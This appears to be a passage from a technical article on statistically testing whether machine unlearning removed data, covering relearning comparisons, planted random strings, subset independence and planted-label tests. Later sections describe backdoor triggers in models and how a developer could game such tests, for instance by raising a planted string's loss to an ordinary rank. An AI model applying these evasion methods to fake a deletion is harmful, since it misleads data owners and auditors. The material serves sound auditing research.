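A better way to isolate old knowledge is to hold back some of the forget set. With the ten cat pictures from the beginning, a tester could train on the nine ordinary cats and check whether the label "chair" returns for the tenth. That label can't be inferred from the other nine, so if it returns more often than in retrained models given the same training, the edited model must have kept it. This doesn't work for a broad skill. Training on some Korean sentences makes a model better at others it hasn't seen, whether or not it once knew the language, so only a comparison with retrained models can show whether the edited model kept any Korean.

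*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) added a control for related knowledge. It concerns people adopted abroad as children, who lose their first language but can relearn its sounds faster than others can learn them, a "savings" effect that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. To reproduce the effect in models, the researchers trained speech recognisers with 109 million parameters on German, then only on French. This was further training rather than an edit, but the question is still whether the resulting model matches one trained without the German data.

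Soon after the models were switched from German to French, their accuracy on German had dropped to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% that a model gets when the audio is shuffled. By the end of training, they recognised French as well as models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7% accuracy). The researchers then trained all the models on German and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. The switched models needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%).

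Some of that advantage might come from having learned any second language, or one related to German. The models that had once learned German needed 12.8% fewer steps than a third group that had learned English before French, with an interval from 10.9% to 14.8%. By these figures, English saved only about 1.7% of the steps, and most of the advantage depended on German itself. Swapping the earliest layers between models reduced the advantage more than swapping any others, which fits the two-weight picture of features that survive near the input.

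The advantage over the French-only models is 0.86 when expressed as an anamnesis index. A tester with only one model in each group could easily have dismissed that as noise. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models for each condition, with different initial weights and data orders, and calculated their intervals across seeds.

### Designing a relearning comparison

The first decision is how many models to train. As in the other tests, each edited model should come from a different original. The relearning run adds its own randomness, but repeated runs on the same model don't count as extra models.

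A claim of matching needs an equivalence test on the relearn times, with limits on both sides. Suppose the developer decides in advance that an anamnesis index between 0.80 and 1.25 is close enough, and that relearn times vary by about 15% between models in each group. If the edited and retrained models turn out equally fast on average, the 90% interval for the index depends on the number of models:

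| Models per group | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.80 to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 to 1.30 | Not shown |
| 5 | 0.84 to 1.19 | Shown |

With five models per group and a measured index of 0.86, as for the speech models, the interval would run from 0.72 to 1.02. This interval would show neither a difference nor a match, so the developer would have to train more models.

Before running the test, the developer should state the relearning budget, including the data, batch size, optimizer, learning rates and number of steps. The budget has to be large enough for the retrained models to make some progress. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one pass over the retain set changed the retrained 1B model's score by −0.001. Dividing RMU's rise of 0.307 by that gives a meaningless ratio of −307, so the difference between the two changes is the better summary there. Mandal and Gottwald use absolute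 values in their ratio, which avoids the minus sign but makes a further loss of forgotten content look like a recovery.

Some models may not reach the target accuracy within the budget. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because they are the slowest learners. The tester can instead rank all the models by relearn time, with those that didn't finish tied for last, and run a permutation test on the ranks. If most of the retrained models don't reach the target, accuracy after a few fixed numbers of steps is more informative than relearn time.

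A positive control shows whether the test can detect leftover information. The tester can make one by changing only the last layer of the original model so that the model stops giving the forgotten answers. If this model relearns no faster than the retrained ones, the test settings are too weak to support any conclusion about the real edit.

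## Tests that need no retrained model

A tester without retrained models can sometimes predict how such a model would treat certain data. If the tester draws strings at random and plants only some of them in the training data, a model trained without the planted strings should not systematically assign them higher probability than the rest. This kind of test requires predicting only one aspect of the reference model's behaviour, whereas the substitutes for retraining described earlier stand in for the whole model. The SWAP test also works without retrained models, but it needs two original models trained for the purpose.

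### One string among a hundred

Suppose a tester writes 100 random strings of ten letters and digits, picks one at random, and adds it to a language model's training data. The developer trains the model, then edits it to remove the string. The tester ranks all 100 strings by the edited model's loss, which is its error in predicting them.

A retrained model would have seen none of the strings, so the planted one would be equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 100. If the planted string has the lowest loss under the edited model, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, in a test for leftover memory alone. An edit that overshoots would give the string the highest loss. If the tester also counts that as a failure, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02, because either extreme rank would count.

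Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. If the tester rejects whenever the planted string is among the k lowest of N, the false positive rate is at most k/N. They meant this to help owners prove that a company trained on their data, but the same argument applies here. The randomness in this test comes from the draw of the string, not from training, so the bound holds for a single model with any seed, batch size or number of passes. The false alarms seen in the two-sample tests can't occur.

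A test on one planted string has little power. Suppose that after the edit, the string's loss is one standard deviation below the average of the held-out strings, and the losses follow a bell curve. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this gap only about 26% of the time. With 20 planted strings and 80 held out, a permutation test on the difference in average loss would detect the same gap about 99% of the time. The extra strings need no extra training runs, but the result still applies only to this edited model, not to the editing method in general.

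Researchers often report the rank as *exposure*, which is log₂ N − log₂ rank. With 1,024 strings, the lowest loss gives an exposure of 10 and the highest gives 0. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) used exposure to judge whether an edit had removed planted numbers from a language model, partly because random variation in training made comparison with a retrained model difficult. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) points out that a model with no memory of a string has an exposure of about 1. An edit that overshoots can therefore lower exposure only from about 1 to 0, and a table that treats lower exposure as better will hide the overshoot.

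As with membership inference attacks, the tester should first run the test on the original model, because some planted data leave no trace to remove. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) planted images of random noise. Some reached the maximum exposure after being inserted only twice, but inserting more copies did not always raise exposure. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that loss-based attacks on ordinary text got no useful signal when the text appeared only a few times in pretraining.

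### Why the strings have to be random

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why the same test fails when it compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. The final version is usually better written, so a model may assign it a higher probability without having trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on reviews and fan pages but none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code avoids both problems, because the alternatives to it are no better or worse written and nobody quotes it.

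Random strings are also a poor guide to natural text because they lack these connections. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on English and German. They added groups of 512 random strings and groups of 512 ordinary sentence pairs to the training data, repeating each group 1, 10 or 100 times. Then they applied gradient ascent to one group at a time.

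After one pass, the model still assigned noticeably higher probability to the random strings than to unseen ones, but its translation quality had dropped little. The ordinary sentences reached the minimum exposure within the pass, and translation quality fell quickly. Similar sentences elsewhere in the training data also lost exposure, which may explain the drop. A retrained model would have translated about as well as the original, because 512 sentence pairs are a tiny fraction of the 4.6 million in the training set.

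A developer who used the random strings to decide how long to run the edit would therefore run it too long for ordinary sentences and underestimate the damage. The experiment used only one original and one reference model, but the two kinds of data behaved very differently. Baluta and colleagues also warn against planting many strings with the same opening words, such as "My secret is". Making one less likely can make all of them less likely, so the edit looks more effective than it would be on unrelated texts.

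A tester who controls the training data can randomise natural examples instead, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues did in their audit. Their results still depended on the kind of picture used. The edit with a lower bound on ε of 142.5 for a random sample of the data had a bound of only 10 when the candidates came largely from classes missing from the retain set.

Passing a test with planted strings is evidence that one kind of trace is absent, provided the test had power. As with the SWAP test, a model with random weights would also pass, so a pass isn't evidence that the edited model matches the counterfactual one. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) shows in small demonstrations that standard checks can also miss the indirect influence of natural data through related features. For instance, a model might stop using a deleted diagnosis but infer it from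 a prescription. A random string has no related features, so planting one can't reveal this problem.

### The subset independence test

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (ICLR 2026) describes a test that needs no planted data. Its premise is that pictures used in training shape the weights together, so the model's responses to them should be statistically linked, while responses to unseen pictures should not be.

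The test relies on the *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC), a measure of dependence between paired observations. Take the heights and weights of n people. One table, K, records how similar each two people are in height, using a kernel, and another, L, records how similar they are in weight. Then

HSIC = Tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

H subtracts the averages from the tables. The trace, Tr, then amounts to multiplying each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adding up the products. HSIC is large if people of similar height tend to have similar weights, and close to zero if height and weight are unrelated.

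Pictures don't come in pairs, so the test makes some:

1. Split a sample of forgotten pictures into two halves and record the activity of one of the model's last layers for each picture.
2. Pair the halves at random, compute HSIC, and repeat for 200 shuffles.
3. Do the same for a sample of retained pictures and a sample of test pictures.
4. Call the forgotten pictures "unseen" if their 200 values look more like those of the test pictures than those of the retained ones.

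It is doubtful that this measures dependence. Dependence appears as a difference between the true pairing and shuffled ones, and here every pairing is a shuffle. With a Gaussian kernel, the average of HSIC over all possible shuffles is exactly

(1 − k̄)(1 − l̄) / (n − 1)

where n is now the number of pictures in each half, and k̄ and l̄ are the average similarities between two different pictures within the first half and within the second. The average therefore reflects how widely the model's responses are spread, and contains nothing about a link between the halves. The paper also offers a proof that HSIC is positive only for trained pictures, but the step that cancels the other terms would cancel the term for trained pictures as well.

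The test may still work in practice, if training spreads a model's responses to its training pictures more widely. The researchers checked this on models retrained without 10% of the data, with five seeds for each combination of dataset and network. They used the test to distinguish samples of 1,000 retained pictures from samples of 1,000 removed ones. The *F1 score*, which is 1 when there are no errors, was 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. With a simpler network, it was 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on pictures of house numbers. By the usual definition of F1, always answering "trained" would score 0.67, so the test was of no use with the simpler network.

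The researchers then applied the test to edited ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. One of the edits, Unroll, estimates the forgotten pictures' effect on the weights and reverses it.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Samples judged unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 87% |
| Random labelling | 98.6% | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 3% |

The test found a failure that a common membership inference attack missed. The attack's success rate was 0.30 on both Unroll and the retrained models, but the test classified nearly all of Unroll's forgotten samples as trained. However, an edited model can pass the test and still clearly differ from the retrained models. Random labelling came within three points of the retrained models in the last column, yet its models misclassified only 1.4% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 6.7% for the retrained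 models.

The test also depends on a forget set drawn at random from the training data. Suppose two test pictures have an average similarity of 0.3, two retained pictures 0.2, and two forgotten pictures 0.6 because all of them show cats. The products in the formula are then 0.49, 0.64 and 0.16. The value for the forgotten pictures is closer to that of the test pictures than to that of the retained ones, so the original model would pass without any edit. To test the removal of one person's photographs, the tester would need many comparable unseen photographs. The smallest samples in the experiments had 400 pictures, so the test isn't suited to a request to remove ten.

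Developers could game the test by optimising it directly, although the paper says an advantage of the test is that it avoids distribution measures with this weakness. HSIC is a smooth function of the layer's activity, so a developer who knows the test could add it to the edit's objective and draw the responses to forgotten pictures together until their spread matches that of test pictures. The data could still influence other parts of the model.

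### Planted wrong labels

Another approach is to teach the model a mistake, as with the mislabelled cat from the beginning, and check whether the edit removes it. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) does this with the *interclass confusion test*. The tester takes equal numbers of pictures from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps their labels before training. The developer then edits the trained model to remove the effect of the swapped pictures, and the tester counts how often the model still confuses the two classes, both on those pictures and on new ones.

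Errors on the swapped pictures show whether the model retains their wrong labels, and errors on new pictures show whether it still tends to confuse the two classes in general. A model trained without the swapped pictures could not have learned the wrong labels or the confusion from them, whatever the training procedure, so an unusual batch size does not count as a failure.

Goel and colleagues tried the confusion test on 110-layer networks, retraining or fine-tuning only the last 1, 10 or 50 layers. When the task was to remove an ordinary class, retraining just the last layer made the model look like one trained without that class. The confusion test still found much of the planted confusion after only the last layer was edited, and found less as the edit covered more layers. It was the only one of their tests to detect an effect on new pictures. Random wrong labels spread over all the classes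 had no detectable effect on those pictures.

An edit may have to teach the model something new in order to pass. If half of the cat and dog examples have swapped labels, the original model can't learn to tell the two apart, but a model retrained with only the correctly labeled half learns to do so fairly well. An edit that never uses the retain set has no obvious way to teach the model the difference.

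A passing score is hard to set. Cats and dogs look alike, so a retrained model would also confuse some of them, and a tester without one can't tell whether a remaining error rate of 10% is normal. Goel and colleagues leave this open, and describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient. The tester can solve part of the problem by randomly choosing which cats and dogs to swap and which to hold out of training. A model trained on neither group should then confuse both equally often. Comparing the edited model's error rates on the two groups would reveal remembered labels, but not a general tendency to confuse cats with dogs, which affects both groups.

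Later work extended the idea from swapped labels to other kinds of harmful data. In 2024, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* studied cases where developers have found only some of the harmful data. When 1% of the training data was manipulated and the developer knew of 80% of the manipulated examples, even retraining without those known examples did not remove the harm. Selective synaptic dampening removed the effect of one kind of *backdoor*, a planted trigger that makes the model misbehave, when the developer knew of only 10% of the manipulated data. Such an edit is useful because it doesn't match the model retrained without the known examples.

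*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, first version 2024) is the 2025 evaluation mentioned earlier, in which edits often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. One of its poisons is random Gaussian noise. Like random strings, noise has the advantage that a model that never trained on it can't be correlated with it except by chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time". *MUBox* (2025) found that success on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One edit preserved accuracy on test pictures when there were 2,500 poisoned pictures, but not when there were 5,000.

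### When the developer knows the test

A deletion request has to identify the data to remove, so the developer always knows part of the test. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) considers a developer who wants to pass the test with less computation than removing the data would take. Such a developer can predict which outputs the data's owner expects and fine-tune the model to produce them.

Tests that use planted strings are easy to game. A developer can draw some random strings, measure the model's typical loss on them, and raise the loss on the planted string to match. The planted string then has an ordinary rank, although its influence may still be in the weights. A developer could also filter out random-looking strings before training, or delete them with special care while neglecting ordinary deletion requests. Tests that use swapped labels can be gamed too, because extra training on correctly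 labelled cats and dogs can repair that one confusion without removing anything else.

Data owners have also used backdoors to check deletion. They plant a trigger in their own data, ask for the data to be deleted, and test whether the trigger still works. *TruVRF* (2024) notes that this check is less accurate if the developer uses a defence that detects and removes backdoors, since the trigger can then stop working without any deletion. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes how a dishonest developer can falsely pass both backdoor checks and checks that replay the recorded steps of the edit.

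Comparing the edited model with a retrained one doesn't remove the incentive to cheat if the developer controls the comparison. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* points out that a developer who is allowed to use fresh randomness at every check, and who isn't bound to the original training procedure, could in principle produce outputs that pass without deleting anything.

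Testers can keep their procedure secret even though they can't hide the forget set. In the example with 20 planted strings and 80 held out, the tester could briefly train the edited model on ten of the planted strings, then rank the losses on the other ten against those on the 80. If the model had never been trained on any planted strings before, this training should lower the losses on both groups about equally, even if it taught the model about random strings in general. If losses fall further on the other ten than on the 80, the edit had only suppressed the planted strings. The held-out strings serve as the control for relearning, so no retrained model is needed.
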